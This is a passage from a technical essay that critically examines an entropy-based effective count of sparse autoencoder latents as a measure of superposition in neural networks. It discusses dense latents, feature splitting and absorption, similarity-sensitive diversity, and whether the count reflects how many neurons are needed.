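The two counts for Pythia-70M differ by less than that. If the count for that layer were 10,000 without an always-on latent, including one with just under 10% of the mass would reduce it to 5,600. Nothing in the paper suggests this happened, but including or excluding one latent can change the count by as much as the gap between the published figures.

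### Whether always-on latents are meaningful

Always-on latents don't appear to be mere accidents of training, which is a reason to hesitate before discarding them. Sun and colleagues tested this on the language model Gemma 2 2B, defining a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE from the activations, and a new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, and dense latents appeared as usual. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

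This is strong evidence that dense latents reflect something in the network's activations. It doesn't show that each one represents a meaningful property, since a direction with a large constant component could also produce them. For that question, the researchers looked at what individual latents do, and they found several types:

- Some track the token's distance from the start of the input, paragraph or sentence.
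- Some fire on nouns, verbs and other content words, mostly in early layers.
- Some appear to follow the current topic, and what they represent changes with the text.
- Some, near the end of the network, raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that start with a particular letter.
- Some affect how confident the model's predictions are, with little direct influence on which token it favours.
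- One pair per layer reconstructs most of the first principal component, and is generally hard to interpret.

The evidence varies in strength. For the latents that affect confidence, Sun and colleagues removed the corresponding direction and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. One latent had a disproportionately large effect, and most of it disappeared when they froze the scaling factor in the network's final normalisation step, which suggests that the latent acts mainly through that factor. For the topic latents, they steered the model along each direction and used another language model to judge which latent the resulting text matched. For the most successful pairs, 2–5% of the verdicts were "unclear" when the judge was given examples from the same context, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other contexts. This is consistent with the latents' meaning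 depending on context, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the dense latents that track something real may not each correspond to a single feature. Dense latents fire together so often that an SAE can reconstruct their subspace equally well from different combinations of directions.

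A dense latent's effect on F is harder to defend if the latent is meaningful. A network that tracks position in the text represents one more feature than an otherwise identical network that doesn't, so a count of features should be 1 higher. In the example where the dense latent has 30% of the mass, F is 768 lower.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If a pair splits the 30% of mass equally, F is about 285, compared with 232 when one latent holds it all, and D₂ is 22 instead of 11. The count therefore depends on whether the quantity is always positive or varies around zero.

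The study measured firing rates, not activation mass, so it doesn't show how much dense latents lower F. At layer 25, the 21 dense latents associated with letters made up 20% of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 100. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to the average L0. Some probably have especially large masses, because a substantial part of the activation vector's length lies along the directions that affect confidence.

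The number of dense latents was stable through the middle of Gemma 2 2B and rose in the last two layers. If Pythia-70M has the same pattern, which no one seems to have checked, the rise could contribute to the fall in F at the end of the network, even if the number of other features stayed constant.

### The missing decoder bias

Most SAEs add a learned constant vector, called the decoder bias, to every reconstruction:

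x′ = b_dec + Σ zᵢdᵢ

SAEs with a decoder bias usually subtract it from the input before encoding. This bias can represent the average activation, so the latents only have to represent deviations from it. Bereska and colleagues omit the decoder bias from the SAEs they train themselves to get a simpler baseline, although this makes reconstruction slightly worse.

Without this constant, the latents also have to reconstruct the average. That could produce an always-on latent, although this is an inference that Bereska and colleagues don't test. Suppose every activation vector contains the same component of length 10, plus 20 features of strength 1 drawn from 1,000 equally common ones, all in perpendicular directions. If one latent represents the constant component, it has 10/30 of the mass and F is about 189. If the constant component's length were 5, F would be about 414. Anything that changes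 the average activation, possibly including dropout or adversarial training, could therefore change F even if the features stayed the same.

The SAE might instead spread the average over many latents by tilting their dictionary vectors towards it, but an L1 penalty would tend to favour a single aligned latent, as it does for the first principal component. The encoder and decoder share weights in these SAEs, so that latent's activation is dᵢ·x plus an offset. This activation is constant only if the activation vectors don't vary along dᵢ, as in the example above. Otherwise, the latent will respond to the variation as well as representing the average.

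Adding a decoder bias may not remove all always-on latents. The SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied have a decoder bias and still contain dense latents.

One could test the effect directly by training SAEs on the same activations with and without the bias and comparing their values of F. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark would be suitable because its features are known and it can add a constant vector to every activation. The vector would need to be much longer than in the standard configuration, where its length is 0.5 and the average length of the activations is 28.

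### Ways to correct for always-on latents

The following table shows the results of several corrections for the example in which an always-on latent has 30% of the mass. That latent fires on every token, with a strength that varies evenly between 18 and 24 and averages 21. On each token, 49 of the 1,000 other latents also fire, each at strength 1.

| Method | F | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, all latents | 232 | Nothing |
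| Magnitude, without the always-on latent | 1,000 | Any feature the latent represents |
| Number of firings | about 960 | The strength of every latent |
| Magnitude of deviations from each latent's median | 931 | The constant part of frequent latents |

Leaving out dense latents is the simplest correction, but it requires a cutoff. Sun and colleagues set it at 10% of tokens for most purposes and 20% when comparing layers. At the 10% cutoff, a latent that fires on 11% of tokens would be left out even though one that fires on 9% would be counted. This correction would also exclude position latents and others with a clear function.

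Counting firings caps any one latent's share at 1/L0, or 2% in this example, because a latent can fire at most once per token. But it also counts a very weak firing as much as a strong one, which may be a particular problem for SAEs with an L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives evidence that latents in a standard autoencoder fire spuriously more often than those in a TopK autoencoder.

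Subtracting each latent's median activation and summing the absolute deviations removes a constant signal but keeps the variation. Latents that fire on fewer than half of the tokens have a median of zero, so their masses don't change. The method can therefore miss dense latents, many of which come in opposite pairs. If each member of a pair fires on 40% of tokens, both medians are zero and the method corrects neither.

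Other corrections change the SAE itself. Adding a decoder bias discards the average activation, which is usually desirable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* similarly divides reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the average. Some researchers have instead penalized latents that fire too often. Sun and colleagues argue against this because the network itself has dense directions. An SAE that can't use a dense latent for such a direction may leave it out or split it among sparser latents, which could raise F without any change in the network.

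The most informative option is to report the two groups separately, giving the dense latents' share of the mass, their effective count and the effective count of the rest. In the example, these are 30%, 1 and 1,000. A reader can still calculate the overall F of 232 from these with the grouping rule, and can see that the low total comes from one latent. Adding the number of latents that fired and the number of tokens examined would also show how much of the dictionary was in use.

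## How split and duplicated latents inflate the count

Wide dictionaries often make the effective count too high, because they contain several latents where a narrower dictionary had one, and Hill numbers treat every latent as completely distinct. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This feature splitting raises F even though the network hasn't changed.

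### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a latent with share p becomes k latents that divide its mass equally. Its term in the entropy changes from −p ln p to

−k × (p/k) ln(p/k) = −p ln p + p ln k

so the entropy rises by p ln k, which multiplies F by k^p. If a latent with 10% of the mass becomes ten latents, F rises by 26%, since 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26. If every latent splits into k, the exponents add up to 1 and F is k times as large, as the replication principle requires. For unequal pieces, k is the effective number of pieces.

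The order of the Hill number determines which splits change the count most. For the eight-latent example, the table shows the effect of splitting either the largest latent (share 0.40) or one of the two smallest active latents (share 0.05) into four.

| Order | Before | Largest latent splits | Small latent splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.36 | 9.33 | 5.74 |
| 2 | 4.26 | 8.70 | 4.29 |
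| ∞ | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Order 2 protects against the splitting of rare latents but not of dominant ones.

Splitting can also hide differences between networks. Suppose one network represents 1,000 equally used features and another 4,000, and both have SAEs with 4,000 latents. If the first SAE splits each feature into four latents, F is 4,000 for both networks. Using identical SAE configurations, as Bereska and colleagues recommend, wouldn't prevent this.

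A larger SAE can also gain latents by combining features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, two of which fire on each input, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". If all combinations are equally common and equally strong, F rises from 6 to 9. With three properties of ten values each, it would rise from 30 to 1,000. Sparsity penalties favour the combined latents. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, a single "blue square" latent fires at √2 ≈ 1.41, whereas separate latents have a total activation of 2. The combined latent therefore has a 29% lower L1 penalty and half the L0.

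### How use grows with the dictionary

*ELROND* reports how the number of latents in use grew with each increase in dictionary size. The inputs were 2,048-dimensional gradients for the concept "monster".

| Dictionary size | Latents selected at least once | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% |
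| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

The number of used latents rose by 41% to 49% with each doubling of the dictionary and showed no sign of levelling off. The ratio of used latents to the 2,048 coordinates rose from 0.73 to 4.5, passing 1 at the second-smallest dictionary, so whether there appear to be more features than dimensions would depend only on the choice of dictionary.

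This is an order-0 count for a single concept, so F may have grown much more slowly or levelled off, as it did at stronger penalties when Bereska and colleagues varied λ and dictionary size.

The amount of splitting also depends on the SAE's training method. Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents on the image model CLIP. With their own encoder-free method, one latent for golden retrievers in the smaller dictionary corresponded to six in the larger one, including latents for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Standard L1 and TopK autoencoders kept a nearly identical retriever latent at both sizes. The researchers also examined all latents that reappeared across random seeds in four vision and language models. With their method, 45–55% of these latents in the smaller dictionary had at least two counterparts in the larger one, compared with 12–37% for L1 autoencoders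 and far fewer for TopK. The larger dictionaries also had a higher L0, 128 instead of 32, so size may not be the only cause. Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same network, could therefore give different counts because one divides concepts more finely.

### Duplicated latents

An L1 penalty does not discourage exact duplicates. If two latents have the same direction, they can share an activation of 1 in any proportion without changing the penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, the duplicate uses one of the k places.

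Choi and colleagues didn't test this reasoning, but their results fit it. They grouped latents so that every pair in a group had a cosine similarity above a threshold, counted all latents in groups of two or more as duplicates, and averaged the count over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Across the four models and nine combinations of size and sparsity, 94% of latents in L1 autoencoders were neither dead nor duplicated on average, compared with 99% in TopK autoencoders. Matching-pursuit autoencoders had the lowest share, at 76%.

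Duplicates were much more common in an incomplete version of the researchers' own method. Of 12,288 latents, 5,564 were duplicates on CLIP and 3,191 on the language model Pythia-160M. If all the latents had equal mass and the duplicates came in pairs, duplication would raise F by about 37% on CLIP and 20% on Pythia-160M. Adding a penalty on similar latents that fire together reduced the number of duplicates to 1 on CLIP and 0 on Pythia-160M.

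A count can be reproducible across random seeds and still include many latents twice. In the incomplete version on CLIP, matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, but this fell to 0.78 after the researchers removed duplicates at the 0.6 threshold.

### New information in larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones miss, and these should raise the count. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* separates the two kinds of growth by adding latents, one at a time, from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768 for a layer of GPT-2. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they supplied missing information. More similar latents tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then represented the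 same information twice.

The researchers repeated the comparison at sizes up to 12,288 latents and found new information at each step. They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first, which broke a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to reach a unique, complete set of indivisible units, and they are unsure whether such units exist. They also conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. If an SAE doesn't converge on a fixed set of units as its dictionary grows, its effective count has no obvious final value.

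### Absorption

Splitting can also make a general latent unreliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent specific to that word fires instead, and its dictionary vector includes a small component in the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the specific latent greatly impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed that component. So on this token, the specific latent supplies the first-letter information that the general one usually supplies. The researchers call this feature absorption.

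This happens because SAEs are trained for sparsity, and when a specific feature always comes with a general one, an SAE can activate one latent for both instead of two. The researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and feature 1 appeared only with feature 0. The SAE's latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed in the direction of both features combined.

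Absorption changes F because it moves mass from the general latent to the specific one. F would be 2.93 if each of the four features had one correct latent, but with absorption it is 3.29, assuming dictionary vectors of length 1. There are still four features and four latents. Absorption can also lower F. If feature 1 were present on 20% of inputs instead of 5%, absorption would leave the general latent with little mass and reduce F from 3.20 to 2.79. Increases are probably more common, because general latents usually have more mass than the specific ones that absorb them.

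Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and its rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. They think their measure underestimates absorption, partly because it only includes cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes latents to mix correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two features, one of which appeared only with the other. The latent should have represented only the more common feature, but its direction also included a component of the rarer one, about a quarter as large, because this lowered the reconstruction error. Increasing the L1 penalty didn't help.

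Such merging lowers the count. If one latent represents k equally strong features with a combined share of p, F is too low by a factor of k^p, the reverse of splitting. Features that have no latent are also missing from F.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had absorbed parts of features that now had their own latents, their vectors should shift along the new latents' directions more than chance would predict. This shift was largest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and much smaller in wider ones, but it was still present with 65,536. A dictionary of that size can therefore have too many latents for some features and too few for others. When F grows with the dictionary, the cause may be splitting or the separation of merged features, and we can't tell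 which from F alone.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but the first part of their dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE and so has more hedging.

### Ecology's remedy

Taxonomists split species too, and a diversity measure shouldn't jump when they do. Leinster and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold proposed a measure that takes similarity into account. For latents, let σᵢⱼ be the similarity between latents i and j, from 0 for wholly distinct to 1 for identical, and define

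oᵢ = Σⱼ σᵢⱼ pⱼ

This is latent i's own share plus the shares of all other latents, each weighted by its similarity to i. They call it the ordinariness of a species. Replacing the share inside the logarithm with oᵢ gives the diversity of order 1,

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln oᵢ)

and the diversity of order 2 is 1/Σᵢⱼ pᵢ σᵢⱼ pⱼ. If all distinct latents have a similarity of 0, then oᵢ = pᵢ and these are the ordinary Hill numbers. Any other similarity gives a lower or equal count.

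Suppose a latent with a share of 0.1 becomes two identical latents with 0.05 each. F rises by 7%, but the similarity-sensitive count doesn't change, because each copy has an ordinariness of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, the same as the original latent. If the similarity between the copies is 0.9 instead of 1, their ordinariness is 0.095 and the count rises by only 0.5%.

Correcting for similarity can reverse which of two communities counts as more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold analysed one subfamily of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rain forest. When they ignored similarity between species, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understory at every order. When they set the similarity between species of the same genus to 0.5, the understory became more diverse at orders above about 1, because most canopy butterflies belonged to one genus. They acknowledge that 0.5 was arbitrary, but point out that ignoring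 similarity also means assuming that different species have nothing in common.

The Vendi scores of Pasarkar and Dieng use eigenvalues in place of shares in the formula for a Hill number. For latents, these can be the eigenvalues of the matrix whose entry (i, j) is √(pᵢpⱼ) σᵢⱼ. With a suitable similarity function, they are non-negative and add up to 1, as shares do. When all latents are completely distinct, the eigenvalues equal the shares. Two identical latents produce one non-zero eigenvalue equal to their combined share, so the Vendi scores also count them as one.

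### Why cosine similarity can't show superposition

The obvious similarity between two latents is the cosine of the angle between their dictionary vectors, squared to avoid negative values. This choice makes it impossible for the count to exceed the number of neurons. Give every dictionary vector length 1, so that σᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ)², and define the N-by-N matrix

M = Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The trace of each dᵢdᵢᵀ is the squared length of dᵢ, which is 1, so the trace of M is also 1. Its squared norm, the sum of the squares of its entries, is

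‖M‖² = Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

The order-2 diversity is 1/‖M‖². M has N non-negative eigenvalues that add up to 1, and ‖M‖² is the sum of their squares, which is smallest when each eigenvalue is 1/N. So ‖M‖² is at least 1/N, and the diversity is at most N.

The same limit, N, applies at every order from 0 upwards. Diversity never rises with the order, so it is enough to prove the limit at order 0, where the diversity is Σ pᵢ/oᵢ, with oᵢ = dᵢᵀMdᵢ. If M is invertible, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives 1/oᵢ ≤ dᵢᵀM⁻¹dᵢ, and the sum of the right-hand sides, weighted by pᵢ, is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is N. If M isn't invertible, the same argument within the space spanned by the dictionary vectors gives an even lower limit. The limit also applies to Vendi scores computed from unsquared cosines, because the weighted similarity matrix then has the same non-zero eigenvalues as M.

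If the five features spaced 72° apart in a layer with two neurons are equally used, F is 5, but the count with squared cosines is exactly 2 at every order. The same happens with large dictionaries. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/512. At that average, 10,000 equally used latents with random directions would have an order-2 diversity of only about 487, because each latent is slightly similar to thousands of others. The index removes duplicates, but it also lowers the count for the small overlaps that make superposition possible, so a ψ computed from it could never be above 1.

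Higher powers of the cosine weaken the effect of small overlaps. With the fourth power, the five features have an order-2 diversity of 2.67, and as the power increases the count approaches 5. But the geometry does not determine which power is correct.

### Thresholds and co-firing

One alternative is to treat latents as identical if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and as distinct otherwise. Small overlaps then have no effect, so the count can exceed N. But the result depends on the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* used 0.7 to match latents between SAEs for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. The six golden retriever latents have pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.5, so they would count as one latent at a threshold of 0.4 and as six at 0.7. If together they had 10% of the mass, F would be 20% higher at 0.7 than at 0.4.

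The count also depends on how one handles negative cosines. In the example with five features, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81. A threshold of 0.7 on the cosine itself leaves all five distinct, but the same threshold on the absolute value reduces the count to 1.67. Using absolute values would sensibly merge the opposite pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found, but it could also merge two unrelated features that happen to have nearly opposite directions.

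Another option is to define similarity by co-firing, for example as the number of inputs on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This identifies duplicates that fire together, regardless of the angles between the network's features, but it misses most splitting because the pieces of a split latent tend to fire on different inputs. Choi and colleagues matched a general baseball latent to seven narrower ones for team names, pitching, field positions and so on, whose overlap on individual tokens was only 0.06 to 0.28. Co-firing does even worse with absorption, because the general latent stops firing exactly where the specific one fires. It would also count different features as similar if they often occur together in the data.

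The choice of input unit can also affect the measured overlap. The golden retriever latents had overlaps of 0.32 to 0.50 when the researchers compared whole images, but latents that fire on the same image can respond to different parts of it. Comparing image patches could therefore make these latents look more distinct.

Treating two latents as duplicates only if they have similar directions and often fire together would be safer, and the penalty that eliminated duplicates in Choi and colleagues' experiments applies only to such pairs. This wouldn't correct for splitting, but one could address that by computing the count over a range of similarity thresholds, much as Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting diversity against both the order and the parameter that converts distances into similarities. A count that barely changes between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 doesn't depend much on near-duplicates.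 If it changes several-fold, a comparison between two networks is convincing only if the same network has the higher count throughout the range.

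## Whether the count says how many neurons are needed

Even if an SAE had exactly one latent for every feature, it would be unclear what its effective count measures. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They call these virtual neurons, so a layer with ψ = 2 simulates two virtual neurons for each real one. On this view, a layer with ψ above 1 has compressed its features too far to keep them all apart, which is how Bereska and colleagues define superposition. They base the interpretation on a theorem about data compression and tested the measure on two kinds of small network.

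### Toy models with known features

The first test used a design that a team at Anthropic introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report in its Transformer Circuits Thread. A toy model takes a list f of artificial feature values, compresses it into a smaller number of neurons, and tries to reconstruct it:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the ReLU filters out weak interference. A model with two neurons and five features represents only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions, unless the features are sparse enough for superposition.

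Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons. Every feature in a model had the same probability of being zero, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across models. Each feature counted 0.7 times as much in the training loss as the one before it. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors from each model, with λ = 0.1. The SAE-based measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from W.

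The paper gives no formula for those reference values, so it isn't clear what they are. It explains that the matrix WᵀW shows how much the feature directions overlap, and reports that two measures computed from W each have a correlation of 0.99 with this overlap. One is the entropy-based measure itself, and the other is an older measure, the sum of the squared weights divided by N. If represented features have directions of length 1 and the others have length 0, the older measure is the number of represented features per neuron.

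If the reference is the entropy formula applied to W, the correlation of 0.94 tests the SAE and not the formula. It shows that an SAE can recover roughly what one could have calculated from W, which is useful because nobody has W for a real network. The older measure failed the same test, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 from the SAE's weights when the expected range was 1 to 4. If the reference is the older measure, the test is more independent.

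In either case, a correlation can't confirm an absolute count, since halving every value of ψ would leave the correlation unchanged but could put many models on the wrong side of 1. If the reference values were spread evenly between 1 and 4, a correlation of 0.94 would also leave a typical random error of about 0.3 features per neuron, even after the best possible rescaling, so a model with a true ψ of 1.2 could easily appear below 1. Reporting the average difference between the two values would have tested the scale directly.

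The models also differed mainly in how sparse their features were, so any quantity that rises steadily with sparsity would have correlated well with the reference. And because all the features in a model were equally sparse, the test didn't include networks with both common and rare features, where the interpretation of F is most problematic.

### Reversing and sorting short sequences

The second experiment tests the claim more directly because it varies the number of dimensions available to the network. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, which converts human-readable programs into transformer weights, on two programs: one that reverses a sequence of up to five symbols and one that sorts it. They used trained projections to compress the resulting networks into fewer and fewer dimensions, and measured F with SAEs of 100 latents. They also tested transformers with matching architectures that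 had learned the tasks from scratch.

The compiled network for reversal has 45 dimensions, but the count settled at 12, so ψ was about 0.3. As the number of dimensions fell towards 12, ψ rose towards 1. Below 12, the count fell along with the number of dimensions, so ψ stayed near 1 while performance worsened and then collapsed. Sorting showed the same pattern with a count of 10, and the transformers trained from scratch had the same counts as the compiled ones.

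Bereska and colleagues suggest that these networks can't use superposition because their features are active on most inputs, which would make interference destructive. They regard the results as indirect evidence that F reflects a real limit on capacity. They generally advise against treating F as an absolute count, but think it may be meaningful as one in such constrained settings.

This is the best evidence for the claim, since the networks got worse when they had fewer dimensions than the original count. But the numbers 12 and 10 come only from the measure itself. Tracr's programs have a known structure, so the paper could have compared these numbers with a count of the variables each program uses, but it doesn't. It also doesn't explain why it has counts for failing networks when its appendix describes measuring only compressed networks with perfect accuracy.

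The test also can't show that order 1 is the right choice, because a network that uses 12 features about equally has Hill numbers close to 12 at every order. A better test would use 12 independent features that are active on most inputs, with one feature having 60% of the activation mass and the other 11 sharing the rest equally. F would then be about 5.1, so on Bereska and colleagues' interpretation, six neurons should be enough. If the network needs to keep 12 independent values, it should start to fail below 12 neurons.

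Finally, ψ never rose above 1 in this test. The results therefore provide no evidence that a ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

### The source coding theorem

The argument for interpreting F as a number of neurons relies on Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem concerns a source that emits symbols drawn independently from a distribution p. A code that preserves the sequence exactly needs an average of at least H / ln 2 binary digits per symbol, where H is the entropy of p in nats. Codes for long sequences can get arbitrarily close to this minimum. For the shares in the eight-latent example, the minimum is 2.42 digits per symbol, and the best code that encodes each symbol separately averages 2.5.

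The theorem gives an average code length. F is the size of an alphabet of equally likely symbols that would need the same length, and Bereska and colleagues call it an effective alphabet size in their discussion of limitations. But in their main argument, they convert F into a number of channels and treat each channel as a neuron. The theorem doesn't justify this step. For example, an alphabet of 26 letters doesn't need 26 wires, because five on/off wires have 32 combinations. Similarly, ten on/off neurons can identify one of 1,024 equally likely latents, and so can a single neuron with 1,024 distinguishable levels. If the theorem had any bearing on the number of on/off neurons needed, that number would depend on the logarithm of F.

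If each feature has its own neuron, a lossless code needs a neuron for every latent that ever fires. In the eight-latent example that is seven neurons, more than the F of 5.36. A code that encodes long sequences together can ignore rare outcomes with little risk of error, but a network layer has to represent each input separately.

A second problem is that the theorem applies only to mutually exclusive outcomes. The shares pᵢ describe a single unit of activation mass, but a layer has to convey all the latents that are active on an input. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 equally used latents, so F is 1,000. Identifying the latent behind one unit of mass takes about 10 binary digits. With the same F, specifying which latents are active takes about 43 digits if any five can be active together, and about 282 if any 50 can.

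In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey also treat an SAE as lossy compression, but they judge it by the length of its description of the network's activations and do not convert bits into neurons. Judging SAEs only by reconstruction error and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse dictionaries, and they wanted to correct this bias.

### How many neurons perpendicular features need

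The phrase "without interference" has a clear meaning if each feature has a fixed direction and one reads its value by projecting the activation vector onto that direction. Interference is absent for every combination of features only if all the directions are perpendicular. A layer with N neurons has at most N perpendicular directions, so the minimum number of neurons is the Hill number of order 0 (the number of features represented, however rarely each one occurs), not the Hill number of order 1.

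The difference can be large. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 1,000 features, one of which has 60% of the activation mass, while the other 999 share the rest equally. By the grouping rule,

F = exp(h(0.4)) × 999^0.4 ≈ 31

so ψ is 0.31. On Bereska and colleagues' interpretation, 31 neurons would be enough and the layer has plenty of room to spare. In fact, 1,000 directions can't all be perpendicular in 100 dimensions. Giving the dominant feature a perpendicular direction of its own doesn't help much, because the other 999 features would still have to share 99 dimensions.

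A result called the Welch bound shows how much overlap is unavoidable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use it in their analysis of a model much like the toy models above. If n directions share N dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least

√((n − N) / (N(n − 1)))

in absolute value, which is about 0.095 in this example. That is a small overlap, but the effects of many small overlaps add up. Shi and colleagues give a related bound on the total, which implies that the average squared cosine between two of the 1,000 directions is at least 0.009. If five other features are active at strength 1 and the overlaps have random signs, the typical interference in a reading is then at least √(5 × 0.009) ≈ 0.21. With 50 active features it is at least 0.67, and it would be hard to tell whether a feature of strength 1 was present.

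Bereska and colleagues give a similar example of a network that uses 1,000 interpretable features but has an F of only 50 because most of them are rarely active. Rarity makes interference less frequent, but it doesn't create more perpendicular directions. Rare features are also the easiest for networks to store in superposition, and F gives them little weight, so F can be low in a layer that relies heavily on superposition.

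The claim is partly right, though. F is never higher than the number of latents used, so if every latent corresponds to exactly one feature with its own direction, a ψ above 1 means there are more features than neurons and some directions overlap. In that ideal case, F is only a lower limit on the number of neurons needed, so a ψ below 1 doesn't rule out superposition.

If latents don't match features one to one, even a ψ above 1 is weak evidence that features share neurons. The SAE may split one feature into several latents, or use a pair of opposite latents for one quantity. For example, if each of 100 neurons carries its own quantity that can be positive or negative, the SAE has 200 latents and ψ is 2, although no two quantities share a neuron. The table compares four layers, assuming that latents are used equally in every row except the first.

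| Layer | ψ | Do feature directions overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features in 100 neurons, one with 60% of the mass | 0.31 | Yes |
| 80 perpendicular features in 100 neurons | 0.80 | No |
| 100 positive or negative quantities in 100 neurons, with two latents each | 2 | No |
| 30 perpendicular features in 30 neurons (three properties with ten values each), with a latent for every combination | 33 | No |

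The only layer with superposition has the lowest ψ. These examples were chosen to make the measure fail, and real networks may be less extreme. But they show that ψ can rank two layers in the wrong order of superposition, as well as place a layer on the wrong side of 1.

### Reading features back

Requiring no interference at all may be too strict. Networks can tolerate some interference, so a more practical question is how many features one can still recover from a layer. Shi and colleagues use a definition by Prieto and colleagues that has two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other, and if a single decoder can reconstruct the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance. The accuracy for feature i is

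R² = 1 − (mean squared error for feature i) / (variance of feature i)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. With a tolerance of ε, every feature must have an R² of at least 1 − ε. Shi and colleagues then define the packing degree as the size of the largest set that meets both conditions, divided by the number of neurons. Like ψ, it is a number of features per neuron, but it requires the features to be recoverable.

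Their simplest example has two features and one neuron. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and the neuron's activation is the first feature minus the second, so it is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. A decoder with a ReLU for each sign recovers both features correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the decoder misses both. Its accuracy is R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

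| Probability of each feature | R² with ReLU decoder | R² with best linear decoder | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the packing degree for the ReLU decoder is 2 in the first two rows and 0 in the others. For linear decoders it is 0 in every row. But an SAE with one latent for each sign gives ψ = 2 in every row, because it always uses the two latents equally. F therefore doesn't indicate whether the features are recoverable. ψ would also be 2 if the activations came from a single quantity of varying sign, with no superposition.

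In larger layers too, the number of neurons needed depends on how many features are active at once and on the decoder. Let k be the maximum number of active features and n the total number of features. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear decoder that works for every combination needs a number of neurons that grows almost in proportion to k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can succeed with a number proportional to k log(n/k), given suitable feature directions. With 1,000 features, increasing k from 5 to 50 raises k log(n/k) about 5.7-fold, but F stays at 1,000 if the features are used equally.

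Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove similar results for a decoder with a ReLU that identifies which features are present. If features occur at random and their directions are well spread out, the decoder succeeds with high probability when the average number present is at most on the order of N/log n. If it must never fail, the limit is on the order of √N for the most evenly spread directions, so quadrupling the number of neurons only doubles the number of features that can be present together. These results require information about simultaneous activity, which F leaves out and L0 or the per-input count would partly provide.

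However, the packing degree is much harder to measure than F because one has to know the features and their directions, which in a trained network are what the SAE is supposed to find. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value to any particular accuracy. But in toy models the features are known, so one could calculate the packing degree for each of Bereska and colleagues' 100 models and compare it with ψ. Agreement would be much stronger evidence than a correlation.

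### The measure as a comparative proxy

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They describe F as a proxy for the diversity of a representation, not a literal count of features, and they list four assumptions behind it:

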